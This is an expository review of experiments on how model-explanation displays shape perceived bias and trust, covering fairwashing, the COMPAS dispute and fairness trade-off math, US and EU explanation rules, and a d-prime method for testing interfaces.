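Kaufman and colleagues report p-values below 0.001 for every result in the perceived-bias and trust columns. An effect of 0.22 reaches that level if the test counts each person's seven judgements separately, as though each group had 525 people (p is then about 0.0004). Counting this way overstates the evidence, as it did in the investment experiments.

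Counting each person once may be too strict, because seven answers give more information than one. If each person's answers had a correlation of 0.5 with one another, the p-value for an effect of 0.22 would be about 0.08. The researchers used a rank-based test, which can give somewhat different p-values but wouldn't remove the problem.

With 75 people per group, a study has a 90% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.53. Detecting an effect of 0.22 with the same probability would take over 430 people per group. The effect of printed contributions on comprehension is therefore secure, and the effect of the fair model on trust probably is too. The effects of chart design on perceived bias and trust are less certain, but all four are in the predicted direction. Combining the explicitness and perceived-bias experiments under the strict count gives p-values of about 0.03 for perceived bias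 and 0.05 for trust.

In the fairness experiment, the fair model also recommended loans to different people than the biased model did, so trust may have risen partly because more participants expected to get one. Some participants thought the fair model discriminated simply because sex and age were among its inputs. All 19 non-binary participants in the study thought the model they saw was discriminatory, whichever version it was.

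The researchers showed the fair model in only one design, so they can't tell whether printed contributions helped readers recognise bias in the biased model or made them more suspicious of loan models in general. Dodge and colleagues avoided this problem by showing both versions of their model in every style. Repeating the explicitness experiment with the fair model would show which explanation is right, because a good display should raise perceived bias only for the biased model.

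### Accurate panels that hide a discriminatory rule

Correll and colleagues tested a display that left out how the inputs had affected the prediction. Their model predicts that every Black male law graduate will fail the bar exam and that all other graduates will pass. The researchers told participants that the model was an AI system developed by computer scientists at a prestigious university.

The model is right for 93.7% of candidates in a data set of about 20,000. Predicting that everyone will pass would be more accurate, because 94.8% of candidates passed. The dashboard gave the model's accuracy but not this pass rate, which readers need to interpret it. The difference of 1.1 percentage points means that the model wrongly fails about 220 more Black men than it rightly fails.

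In the experiment, 83 participants in three groups each judged whether eight candidates would pass. The basic display had the candidate's profile, the model's prediction and the note about the university. Another version added statistics on the model's accuracy. The full version also had charts comparing the candidate with others on each measure, such as grades, and short profiles of three similar candidates with their actual exam results. If these profiles had given the model's predictions instead, readers might have noticed that the model predicted failure for every Black man.

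All the added information was accurate, but none of it showed that the model used only race and gender. Charts of grades and test scores could easily suggest that the model used grades and scores too. Correll and colleagues call such material "trust junk", a term from earlier work for displays that raise trust without a meaningful connection to the model or its data.

People who saw the full display agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the other two groups combined (p = 0.0025). Following the model accounted for 89.3% of their mistakes, compared with 75.3% in the other groups. Average trust was 16.8 with the basic display and 25.3 with the full one. The group that saw only the accuracy statistics averaged 20.1, which was not significantly different from either.

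The accuracy figure can't explain the rise in agreement on its own, because the group that saw it without the extra panels agreed with the model less often. Agreeing with the model may still seem reasonable, since it was right 93.7% of the time and participants were right only two-thirds of the time.

The evidence that the panels made the model look fairer is weaker. Participants rated the model's fairness by race, fairness by gender, overall bias and ethics. Only the rating for race differed significantly between the groups, at 3.9 out of 7 for the basic display and 4.8 for each of the others (p = 0.035). With four tests, the chance of at least one result below 0.05 from luck alone is up to 19%, and the difference for race would not be significant after a standard correction (0.035 × 4 = 0.14).

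Participants' own words support the researchers' interpretation. In the basic group, 12 of 28 participants mentioned a problem with race or gender, and fewer did so in the other groups. No participant identified the rule, but three came close enough for partial credit, including one who named race and family income.

### Adding contributions and adding panels

Adding information made the loan model look more biased in the explicitness experiment but made the bar-exam model look fairer, or at least more trustworthy, probably because the researchers added different kinds of information. Kaufman and colleagues printed how much each input, including sex, had moved the score. Correll and colleagues added facts about the candidates and the model's accuracy but did not show how much each input contributed.

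An attribution chart would have made the bar-exam rule obvious. Suppose that 10% of candidates are Black and half of every group are men. The model then passes 95% of candidates, so the average score is 0.95, while a Black man scores 0. His interventional Shapley values are −0.675 for race, −0.275 for gender and zero for everything else. A reader would see bars for race and gender and none for his grades.

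The conditional version would be less clear, because test scores and family income could have their own bars if they differ by race. A reader might then conclude that the model was mostly judging academic ability.

Extra material may also distract readers when the contributions are visible. In Kaufman and colleagues' perceived-bias experiment, both versions of the chart showed the contribution of sex, but people perceived less bias when the chart also opened CP profiles. This is weak evidence (p = 0.10 by the strict count), and the other version was also simplified, which may have contributed to the difference. No experiment has varied the contributions and the extra panels separately for the same biased model. Such an experiment would show whether readers can still detect a bias from the contributions when a crowded dashboard surrounds them.

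### Fairwashing

Correll and colleagues call their result fairwashing, which means explaining an unfair model in a way that makes it look fair. This can happen unintentionally, for example if a design team adds accuracy figures and profiles of similar customers because users asked for them.

*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey, describes how a company can deliberately mislead an auditor. The company builds a substitute model that makes nearly the same predictions as the real one but has fair-looking explanations, and shows the auditor those explanations. Suppose a lender has 800 male and 200 female applicants, and half of each group meet its income rule. It lends to all 400 men who qualify but refuses 50 of the 100 women who do. A substitute model that uses only the income rule agrees with 950 of the lender's 1,000 decisions, so the lender could truthfully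 tell an auditor that a rule based only on income matches 95% of its decisions.

*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) describes measuring the agreement separately for each group, which would catch this lender. Here the agreement is 100% for men and 75% for women. But an honest substitute may also fit some groups worse than others, so a difference is a reason to investigate and doesn't prove deception. Approval rates would expose this lender without any explanation, since it approves 50% of men and 25% of women.

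A company can also design a model to mislead the software that explains it. LIME and SHAP feed the model altered versions of real cases and measure how its predictions change. Many of these altered cases are unlike any real person, so a model that can detect them can apply a harmless rule to them while discriminating against real applicants. The chart will then show no bar for sex.

A lender may not need to tamper with anything, because several counterfactual explanations can be true of the same refusal. A woman might have got her loan either if she had earned $5,000 more or if she had been a man. If the lender mentions only her income, it has said nothing false, and she can't tell that it left out the other explanation.

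### Bias through a proxy feature

Attributions can expose discrimination only if readers understand the labels. In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2024) tested this with 350 Americans, who judged whether borrowers would repay small loans on time. The loans were real, but the researchers invented each borrower's gender, set the repayment rates at 60% for men and 40% for women, and then trained a model on the data.

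Some participants saw the borrower's gender. Others instead saw the borrower's university, which acted as a proxy for gender because it could be a women's college. Everyone saw the model's predictions for ten borrowers. The model predicted that three of the five men and two of the five women would repay on time. About 60% of participants also saw a bar chart of how much each input contributed to the prediction.

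When the bias came through gender, the chart helped people recognise it. On a five-point scale of agreement that the model was fair across genders, people with the chart scored 0.89 points lower than people without one. When the bias came through the university, the chart made no significant difference to this score.

In both cases, however, the chart made people's decisions less fair. It lowered the share of women they expected to repay by 13 percentage points when the borrower's gender was visible and by 7 points when the university was. Each participant judged five women, so a 13-point drop is roughly equivalent to two in every three participants turning down one more woman. Expectations for men did not change significantly. People who saw the bias in the chart still followed the model more closely than people who had no chart.

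Without the chart, people relied on their own ideas about a university's reputation, but with it, several took the model's weight on the college as a fact about the college's quality. One wrote of a borrower from a women's college, "The applicant didn't go to a good college". These participants resembled the data scientist who found a reason for the extra income of 38-year-olds.

The chart also made people more accurate, by four points when they saw gender and two when they saw the university. But this follows from the invented data, in which women really were less likely to repay, so agreeing with the biased model counted as accurate. The experiment can't show how explanations affect accuracy when a model underestimates women who would have repaid.

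The researchers also counted "neutral" answers as agreement with the model's prediction, which may have exaggerated how closely people followed it. According to their analysis of written comments, many people who recognised the bias chose neutral, so some of them may have been declining to follow the model.

### Telling readers that the model is biased

After participants had judged the first ten borrowers, Goyal and colleagues told them all that the model had approved women at about 65% of the rate for men, below the 80% that decision-makers should aim for. Some of those who saw universities also received a chart showing which ones were associated with women. Everyone then judged ten more borrowers.

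The table shows the changes in how fair people thought the model was (on the five-point scale) and in the parity of their own decisions. Parity is the approval rate for women divided by the rate for men, so an increase means more equal treatment. The model's decisions alone had a parity of 0.67. Results marked "n.s." were not statistically significant.

| Change | Gender visible: perceived fairness | Gender visible: parity | University visible: perceived fairness | University visible: parity |
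|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding the contribution chart | −0.89 | −0.13 | +0.11 (n.s.) | −0.10 |
| Disclosing the bias, no chart | −0.29 (n.s.) | +0.09 (n.s.) | −0.21 (n.s.) | +0.04 (n.s.) |
| Disclosing the bias, with chart | −0.01 (n.s.) | +0.09 (n.s.) | −0.43 | +0.10 |
| Disclosing the bias and the college link, no chart | | | −0.42 | +0.06 (n.s.) |
| Disclosing the bias and the college link, with chart | | | −0.66 | +0.16 |

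Disclosure worked best for people who saw universities, because they had the most to learn from it. They became more critical of the model, and those who also had the chart made more equal decisions. With both, they could see that the model was biased and which of the borrower's details carried the bias. For people who saw gender, the chart had already revealed the problem, and disclosure did not further change how fair they thought the model was.

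The improvement in decisions mostly offset the harm done by the chart. People who had both the chart and the full disclosure knew more about the model than people who had neither, but their decisions were no fairer (the difference in parity was +0.03, not significant). A lender that adds both to its staff's screens may end up with staff who know that the model is biased but approve the same applicants as before.

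No group judged a second set of borrowers without the disclosure, so some of the change after it could come from practice or from people guessing what the researchers wanted. Some participants were unmoved, including one who wrote that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to". The warning labels in the investment experiment had a larger effect, but those participants could choose a different model.

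In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) asked 48 Americans to grant or deny parole to fictional candidates without AI, with an AI recommendation, and with a recommendation plus a chart of the AI's supposed bias against an ethnic group. In the last condition, the chart accompanied every decision and had a line for the overall bias and a bar for each input's share of it. The researchers generated the charts at random and made the recommendations right half the time.

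The researchers report that the chart made people fairer. The gap between a participant's accuracy for Black and white candidates averaged 26.6 points without AI, 16.7 with the recommendation, and 11.1 with the recommendation and the chart. But participants made 8 decisions without AI, 16 with the recommendation, and 32 with both. The researchers ignored the direction of each gap, so gaps due to chance could not cancel out. Such gaps tend to be larger when people make fewer decisions, so chance could explain some of the decline.

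Chance alone produces this pattern. Participants were right about 60% of the time in all three conditions. Someone who is right that often for both groups will show an average difference between the groups of about 27 points over 8 decisions, 19 over 16 and 14 over 32. The measured differences are no larger, so they are not evidence that participants were biased at the start or that the chart made them fairer. Daish and colleagues say their simulation before the study showed that the unequal numbers of decisions would not matter, but this calculation suggests that they matter a great deal.

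People agreed with the AI 56.6% of the time with the chart and 58.9% without it, which was not a significant reduction. They also found the system harder to use with the chart, and they correctly identified which group the AI was treating unfairly, if any, only 60% of the time. A fair test would have everyone make the same number of decisions in each condition and check whether they overrule the AI more often when the chart shows a strong bias.

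### Explanations written by language models

Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, had 128 people rate seven explanation charts both with and without accompanying text. The charts included a SHAP plot of one patient's risk of death, a ranking of inputs to a credit model and a heat map of a faulty circuit board. OpenAI's language model GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the text from an image of each chart and some background information.

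With the text, agreement with "I understand how the model works" rose from 3.61 to 3.96 on a five-point scale, and trust in the prediction rose from 3.76 to 4.01. The improvement appeared with all seven charts. In a mediation analysis, the increase in perceived understanding accounted for nearly all of the increase in trust.

This seems to contradict Kaufman and colleagues' finding that people who understood a model better trusted it less, but the two studies measured different things. Kaufman and colleagues tested people's understanding of a model with a large bias, while Truss and colleagues asked people how well they felt they understood models with no planted bias. Among Kaufman and colleagues' participants, perceived and tested comprehension had a correlation of only 0.33, so felt understanding accounted for about 11% of the variation in test performance. Truss and colleagues acknowledge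 that their text may have created an illusion of understanding.

The time people spent on each page supports this doubt. They spent only about 5% longer on pages with text, a difference that could be due to chance, even though the published example of the text is close to 200 words long and takes most of a minute to read. They either skimmed the text or read it instead of studying the chart.

The text was also partly promotional. The researchers instructed the language model to end by saying how the explanation helps users and to mention any relevant improvements in accuracy. The text about the circuit board included an earlier study's finding that heat maps had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. Like the accuracy panel on the bar-exam dashboard, this gives readers a reason to trust the system but doesn't help them judge a particular prediction.

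A language model given only a chart can't report a bias that the chart leaves out. From the bar-exam dashboard, it could have described grades, accuracy statistics and similar candidates. It might do better with a chart like Goyal and colleagues', because its text could explain that Bryn Mawr is a women's college, so a negative bar beside its name counts against women. Their participants needed a separate disclosure to learn this. An experiment could give readers the same university chart with a human-written disclosure, text from a language model, or neither, and compare how many women they approve.

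## A disputed risk score and the laws that require explanations

Dodge and colleagues trained their biased model on records of defendants in Broward County, Florida, and van Berkel and colleagues built their reoffending scenario from the same data. Those records are widely available because of a dispute about racial bias. The county used COMPAS, a commercial program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending from 1 to 10, to help decide whom to hold before trial. In 2016 ProPublica's news investigation *Machine Bias* concluded that the scores were biased against Black defendants. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, analysed the same data and rejected that conclusion. The two sides largely agreed about the numbers but disagreed about which ones to compare.

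### One table, two comparisons

ProPublica reporters obtained the scores of 18,610 people through a public records request and searched court records for later arrests. The main comparison in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* covers 7,214 people. It treats scores of 1 to 4 as low risk and scores of 5 to 10 as higher risk, and counts a new arrest within two years as reoffending. The table shows the results for the two largest groups, with some percentages calculated from the published counts.

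| | Black defendants (3,696) | White defendants (2,454) |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended | 51% | 39% |
| Had a higher-risk label | 59% | 35% |
| Had a higher-risk label, among those who did not reoffend (false positive rate) | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| Had a low-risk label, among those who reoffended (false negative rate) | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Reoffended, among those with a higher-risk label | 63% | 59% |
| Reoffended, among those with a low-risk label | 35% | 29% |

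ProPublica emphasised the score's errors. Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be labelled higher risk, while white defendants who did reoffend were more likely than Black ones to be labelled low risk.

*Response to ProPublica*, by equivant (Northpointe's later name), defends the scores on two other measures. Predictive parity means that people with the same label reoffend at about the same rate in each group, and ProPublica's own figures of 63% and 59% are close to parity. Accuracy equity means that the score ranks people equally well within each group. When ProPublica compared pairs of defendants, the score ranked their risk correctly 62.3% of the time for Black defendants and 62.5% for white defendants. Northpointe's earlier study had put these figures at 67% and 69%.

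The small gaps in reoffending between people with the same label count against ProPublica's conclusion. If COMPAS had simply been harsher on Black defendants, those with a higher-risk label should have reoffended less often than white defendants with the same label, but they reoffended slightly more often. This comparison has a weakness because the average reoffending rate within a label depends on how many people are close to its edges, the infra-marginality problem that Tong and colleagues studied.

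### Why both charts can be right

Suppose a program labels each person in two groups of 1,000 as high or low risk. In Group A, 50% of people reoffend, and in Group B, 30% do. In both groups, 60% of the people labeled high risk and 20% of those labeled low risk reoffend. If h people in Group A are labeled high risk, 0.6h + 0.2(1,000 − h) must equal 500, so h is 750. In Group B, the same sum must equal 300, so h is 250.

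| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High risk, reoffended | 450 | 150 |
| High risk, did not reoffend | 300 | 100 |
| Low risk, reoffended | 50 | 150 |
| Low risk, did not reoffend | 200 | 600 |
| Reoffending among high-risk people | 60% | 60% |
| Reoffending among low-risk people | 20% | 20% |
| False positive rate | 300/500 = 60% | 100/700 = 14% |

A calibration chart of these 2,000 people would show identical bars for the two groups. A chart of false positive rates would show one bar about four times as tall as the other. The calibration chart suits a judge who knows a person's label and wants to know how likely that person is to reoffend. The false positive chart suits someone who won't reoffend and wants to know how likely he is to be labelled high risk. A reader who sees only one of the charts can't work out the other, although the four counts at the top of the table are enough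 to produce both.

The conflict isn't special to these numbers. Let p be the reoffending rate in a group, v the share of high-risk people who reoffend, and t the share of reoffenders who have the high-risk label. Then:

false positive rate = t × [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − v) / v]

The false positive rate is 0.9 × 1 × 2/3, or 60%, for Group A and 0.5 × 3/7 × 2/3, or about 14%, for Group B. Two groups with the same v but different p can't have both the same t and the same false positive rate, unless everyone with the label reoffends or no reoffender has it.

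*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) proves a more general version, for scores with any number of levels. If a score is calibrated, the scores in each group add up to the number of people in that group who reoffend. Suppose that people who don't reoffend have the same average score, x, in every group, and that people who do reoffend have the same average score, y, in every group. Then (1 − p)x + py = p in a group with reoffending rate p, so x = (1 − y) × p/(1 − p). Two groups with different reoffending rates can both satisfy this only if y = 1 and x = 0, meaning that the score predicts perfectly. If 60% and 20% are the scores in the example, non-reoffenders average 0.44 in Group A and 0.26 in Group B.

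Northpointe therefore couldn't have redesigned COMPAS so that both charts came out even, unless its predictions were perfect. This doesn't excuse the size of the gap, because a more accurate score would make fewer errors in both groups. The mathematics also doesn't settle which measure a court should care about, so a court could decide that wrongly jailing people matters more than calibration and choose its cut-offs accordingly.

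### Other ways to present the same records

*Machine Bias* opens with a Black woman whom COMPAS had rated high risk but who had no new charges, and a white man whom it had rated low risk but who was serving eight years for a later burglary. The pair is consistent with the error rates, but the opposite pair could also have been drawn from the data, since 349 white defendants were labeled higher risk and did not reoffend, and 532 Black defendants were labeled low risk and did.

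ProPublica also reported that Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a higher score after controlling for earlier crimes, later reoffending, age and sex. According to the published coefficients, a man aged 25 to 45 who faces a felony charge, has no earlier crimes and does not reoffend has about an 18% chance of a higher-risk label if he is white and 26% if he is Black. A reader could draw the causal conclusion that being Black raises the score. But the regression leaves out most of defendants' answers to the COMPAS questionnaire, so answers that correlate with race could account for the difference. Those answers would then be proxy features, which may also be unfair but call for a different remedy.

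The choice of groups also affects how well calibrated a score looks. Among people rated high risk, 47.5% of women and 61.2% of men reoffended within two years, a difference that a calibration chart by race alone would not show.

Three years later, *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) reported that ProPublica had kept some reoffenders followed for less than two years but removed non-reoffenders in the same position. This error raised the reoffending rate in the data from 36.2% to 45.1%. It had little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, because the first uses only non-reoffenders and the second only reoffenders. It affects calibration more. If the error rates for all defendants stay as published, correcting the reoffending rate lowers the share of higher-risk people who reoffended from 61% to about 52%. The bars in Northpointe's preferred chart would therefore be shorter,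 while those in ProPublica's would hardly change.

Neither chart can show whether arrests are a good measure of crime. If the police were more likely to arrest Black people for the same conduct, some of the difference in reoffending rates would reflect policing, and this would affect both sides' figures.

The dispute shows that the choice of chart matters to a public argument, because two organisations compared different percentages from the same records and reached opposite conclusions. It can't show how many readers either comparison persuaded, because nobody assigned readers at random to one version, and *Machine Bias* also gave them individual stories and a headline about bias. An experiment could give half of its participants the calibration chart from the example and the other half the chart of false positive rates, then ask both groups whether the program is fair.

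### The reasons a US lender must give

ProPublica could compare groups because Florida's open-records laws gave it everyone's scores, whereas someone who is refused a loan usually sees only the explanation of her own refusal. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require lenders to send refused applicants an adverse action notice that gives the specific reasons or says they have a right to receive those reasons.

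The official interpretation, in the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* (the CFPB is the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for the rules), sets several conditions:

- The lender must disclose the principal reasons, and they must accurately describe the factors that it actually considered or scored.
- The lender must name the real reason even if its connection with creditworthiness is unclear. The example is "age of automobile".
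- The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence".
- No fixed number of reasons is required, but more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.

*The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) describes four reasons as a maximum, but the comment only recommends that limit. The paper also finds in the legislative history that a primary goal of the law was to educate consumers. Letting lenders omit how and why a factor counted against an applicant works against that goal. An applicant who reads "length of residence" has to guess which way it counted, and she may mistake it for advice, as people do with attribution charts.

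The comment contains very little about format. A notice may appear on one or both sides of a form or letter, and lenders may design their own forms or use the sample in the regulation, according to the copy on CustomsMobile. The sample lists ready-made reasons, such as "length of employment" and "no credit file". The comment does not require lenders to check whether applicants understand the reasons.

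### Two correct methods, two different letters

Lenders can also choose the method for selecting the reasons they give. The comment allows them to compare the applicant with those who only just passed or with all applicants, or to use any other method that gives substantially similar results. Suppose an applicant scores 25 points for her level of debt and 20 for the length of her credit history. Applicants who only just passed average 40 and 30, so compared with them she falls furthest short on debt. All applicants average 42 and 45, so compared with them she falls furthest short on credit history. A lender could lawfully list either reason first. The length of a Shapley bar can likewise change when the baseline changes.

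Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, examine a method that a US bank has proposed for complex models. The method uses a version of Shapley values to rank factors by how much of the gap between the applicant and a reference applicant each accounts for. In the bank's example, the reference applicant is at the favourable 75th percentile on every input. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference applicant close to the approval line, because the letter should explain why the lender refused the applicant instead of approving her.

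Their example of interacting factors shows a harder problem. A short credit history and heavy use of available credit together raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but neither raises it alone. Late payments raise it by 3 and recent credit inquiries by 2.5. The Shapley method splits the 4 equally, which gives the first two factors 2 each, so a letter with two reasons names late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either factor in the letter. If the lender had a wrong figure for her credit use, the letter would give her no reason to check it.

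Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone fails in a different case. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are, correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so neither seems to matter. A letter listing four reasons would have named all four factors in the first example, but models often have many more than four inputs.

This analysis covers a proposed method, not letters that lenders have sent. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (2024) comes somewhat closer by testing the usual explanation methods on consumer finance data. It found that they could highlight features that applicants can't change, or whose change would not get them approved. *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (2023) reports disagreement about whether real notices educate consumers, and cites analysts who think consumers can rarely act on them. There seems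 to be no published study that compares a sample of real notices with the models behind them and tests what the recipients understood, so the evidence shows how such letters can mislead but not how often they do.

### US rules in late 2026

Regulation B still requires lenders to disclose the actual reasons for an adverse credit decision, whatever software they use, but the CFPB has withdrawn some of its guidance on applying that duty to algorithms. CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) told lenders that using a complex algorithm did not excuse them from giving specific reasons. The agency withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025, as CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* records. Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements* (2025) also lists Circular 2023-03, on the proper use of the sample forms, among the withdrawn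 documents.

A more substantial change affects charts that compare groups. According to CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, a rule issued in April 2026 removed the "effects test" from Regulation B, which had allowed claims against neutral-looking practices that harmed a protected group without sufficient business justification. Before the rule took effect on 21 July 2026, a chart showing that a lender approves 60% of men and 45% of women could have supported a claim under Regulation B even if nobody intended to discriminate. Such a claim now needs proof of intent.

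The CFPB says the change brings the regulation into line with the statute. The National Consumer Law Center argues in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* that the change contradicts 50 years of consistent interpretation, and describes a pending lawsuit to overturn it. It also notes that the section on adverse action notices is unchanged, and that claims based on effects are still possible for mortgages under the Fair Housing Act and for other loans under some state laws.

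The campaign group Better Markets complained in November that a federal bank regulator's AI framework ignores the risks of algorithms denying credit without clear reasons, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026).

Colorado is going further than the federal rules. From 1 January 2027, its amended AI law will require banks to disclose their use of AI, show customers all the data AI used in refusing them, and let them correct mistakes (Crosman, 2026, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*). The state has also adopted rules that extend the law's definition of financial services to loan servicing and debt collection (PYMNTS, 2026, *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection*).

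Showing customers all the data should help them find errors, which a list of four reasons may not do. It could also hide what mattered, as the accurate extra panels did on Correll and colleagues' bar-exam dashboard. Colorado banks could reduce this risk by putting the principal reasons before the complete data.

### What the EU requires, and when

The EU's AI Act has applied in general since 2 August 2026, but an amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), postponed many duties for high-risk systems.

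| Part of the AI Act | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Article 50: transparency about chatbots, AI-generated content, and systems that read emotions or biometric data | In force since 2 August 2026 |
| Requirements for high-risk systems listed in Annex III, including credit scoring and recruitment | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| Requirements for high-risk systems covered by the product laws in Annex I, including those on medical devices | Postponed to 2 August 2028 |
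| Article 86: right to an explanation of a decision | Not postponed, but hard to use yet |

The Article 50 duties apply whether or not a system is high-risk, as Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains. They would require a bank to tell customers that its chatbot is an AI, but not to explain why it refused a loan.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people the right to clear and meaningful explanations of an AI system's role in a decision that significantly affects them, and of the main elements of that decision, according to Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide written before the amendment. The organisation that uses the system, such as a bank, must provide the explanation. Article 13 requires the system's supplier to give the bank the information it needs.

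The amending law did not change Article 86 or the general starting date, so the right to an explanation formally already exists. But it covers only high-risk systems in Annex III, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk, along with Article 13, don't apply until December 2027. Under the amended Article 111, the Act will cover high-risk systems already on the market by then only if their design later changes significantly, with a separate deadline of August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities. Read literally, this exempts every private lender's current scoring system, so a customer refused credit in December 2026 would probably struggle to rely on Article 86.

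She would do better with the General Data Protection Regulation, which already applies. SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), a blog post, reports that a mobile operator refused an Austrian woman a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. On 27 February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice held that whoever is responsible for such an assessment must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that she can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm or listing every step of the calculation isn't enough.

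This ruling comes closer than the other rules described here to regulating what readers understand. It leaves the format open, so a bank could use a sentence, a table or a bar chart. It sets no test of whether a customer has understood the explanation, and an explanation that complies may still not show her whether the decision was wrong. A defendant wrongly labelled high-risk could learn exactly which answers raised his score and still have no way to prove that he would not have reoffended.

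## How to test an explanation interface before it is used

Where the law sets no test of what readers conclude from an explanation, a lender, court or hospital can run its own test before using a display, with methods from the experiments described so far.

### Decide what readers should conclude

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, argue that an explanation is valuable only if it improves a stated decision. Testers should therefore write down the possible actions, the possible facts, how good each action is under each fact, and the prior probability of each fact. In their example, a physician decides whether to order a biopsy. A biopsy that finds disease scores 1, an unnecessary one scores 0, and no biopsy scores a fixed amount in between.

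Testers who haven't stated which decision the display should support tend to ask whether people like the explanation, which can favor a bad display. In the bar-exam experiment by Correll and colleagues, satisfaction averaged 34.2 among people who saw the fullest and most misleading dashboard, compared with 26.4 among the others.

Each conclusion needs a question with a known answer, for example:

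| Reader | Conclusion the display should support | Test question |
|---|---|---|
| Customer refused a loan | Which change in her details would have led to approval | "Which of these four changes would have got you the loan?" |
| Judge who sees a risk score | Whether the program wrongly labels one group high-risk more often | "Among people who did not reoffend, which group had more high-risk labels?" |
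| Doctor who sees a warning | Whether to act on it for this patient | "Would you order the test?" |

The lender should also ask whether the change would make the customer more likely to repay, and offer "can't tell from this screen" as an answer, which is the correct one for an attribution chart.

Guo and colleagues recommend two checks before testing the explanation itself. The first is to calculate how much better a perfect reader would do by using every detail of each case than by always taking the same action. In their hospital data, the gain was about a quarter of the baseline score, so an explanation could help. The second is to have some people decide without the explanation, which shows how much of that gain they still miss.

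They applied these checks to two published experiments. In one, people judged whether product reviews were positive. The explanations added almost nothing to what people had already worked out from the text, and accuracy changed by between −2 and +1 points. In the other, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews, which they did badly without help. Highlighting the words that mattered to the model raised their accuracy by 10 points, but highlighting random words raised it by 7. A lender that compares a chart only with no chart could therefore attribute a gain to the chart's content when any chart would have produced it. Also testing a sham chart, such as one with bars of random length, would guard against this.

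### Show two models in two displays

To test whether a display reveals discrimination, the lender needs one model it knows is biased and one it knows is not. It pairs each model with both the current display and the proposed one, and randomly assigns each reader to one of the four combinations. Everyone answers the same question, such as "Does this model treat men and women unfairly?" Each reader sees only one model because a reader who saw both could find the biased one by comparing them, which a customer or loan officer usually can't do.

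Suppose the test produces these results (the numbers are invented):

| | Display A | Display B |
|---|---|---|
| Readers who call the biased model unfair | 60% | 50% |
| Readers who call the fair model unfair | 50% | 15% |
| Average of the two | 55% | 32.5% |
| d-prime | 0.25 | 1.04 |

Average scores are the wrong basis for choosing between displays A and B, because they don't show whether readers can tell the biased model from the fair one. Readers of A flag the fair model almost as often as the biased one, while readers of B flag the biased model more than three times as often as the fair one. A tester who relied on the averages would choose A, which has the higher one, to make readers alert to bias, or B to make them trust the bank.

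D-prime (written d′) measures this ability separately from how readily people raise an alarm. It comes from signal detection theory, which assumes that each reader forms an impression of how unfair a model looks and flags it if the impression passes some threshold. Impressions of the fair model and the biased model form two bell curves. As *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) explains, d′ is the distance between their centres in standard deviations:

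d′ = z(share who flag the biased model) − z(share who flag the fair model)

Here z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 60% becomes 0.25 and 15% becomes −1.04. Display A has a d′ of 0.25 − 0 = 0.25, and display B has a d′ of 0 − (−1.04) = 1.04. These values mean that readers who saw both models side by side would pick out the biased one about 57% of the time with display A and about 77% with display B.

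If nobody flags the fair model, z is infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which covers tests of how well people check AI output, describes a standard correction that adds one half to the count of flags and one to the number of judgements. If none of 40 readers flags the model, the corrected rate is 0.5/41, or 1.2%.

Display B's drawback is that its readers miss 50% of the biased models, compared with 40% for A's readers. For every 100 readers shown a biased model and 100 shown a fair one, B produces 10 more misses but 35 fewer false alarms. If biased and fair models are equally common, A is the better display only when a miss is more than 3.5 times as bad as a false alarm. A court choosing a risk score may well consider a miss that much worse.

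Even then, the court might do better to keep B and lower its readers' threshold, for instance by telling them that missing a biased model is worse than flagging a fair one. If they flagged fair models as often as A's readers do, and d′ stayed the same, they would catch about 85% of biased models. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) similarly recommends reporting the threshold as well as d′ when comparing decision-support designs, since two designs can lead to equally good performance but different kinds of errors.

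### Make the models differ only in their bias

The lender has to choose a fairness measure before it can call either model biased. A reader who flagged COMPAS could be right or wrong depending on the measure. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) raises the same problem for people who oversee hiring software, along with the question of whether they would be bound by the software provider's interpretation of fairness. Testing with a model that fails every common measure avoids the dispute, but readers who notice such a crude bias may miss a subtler one.

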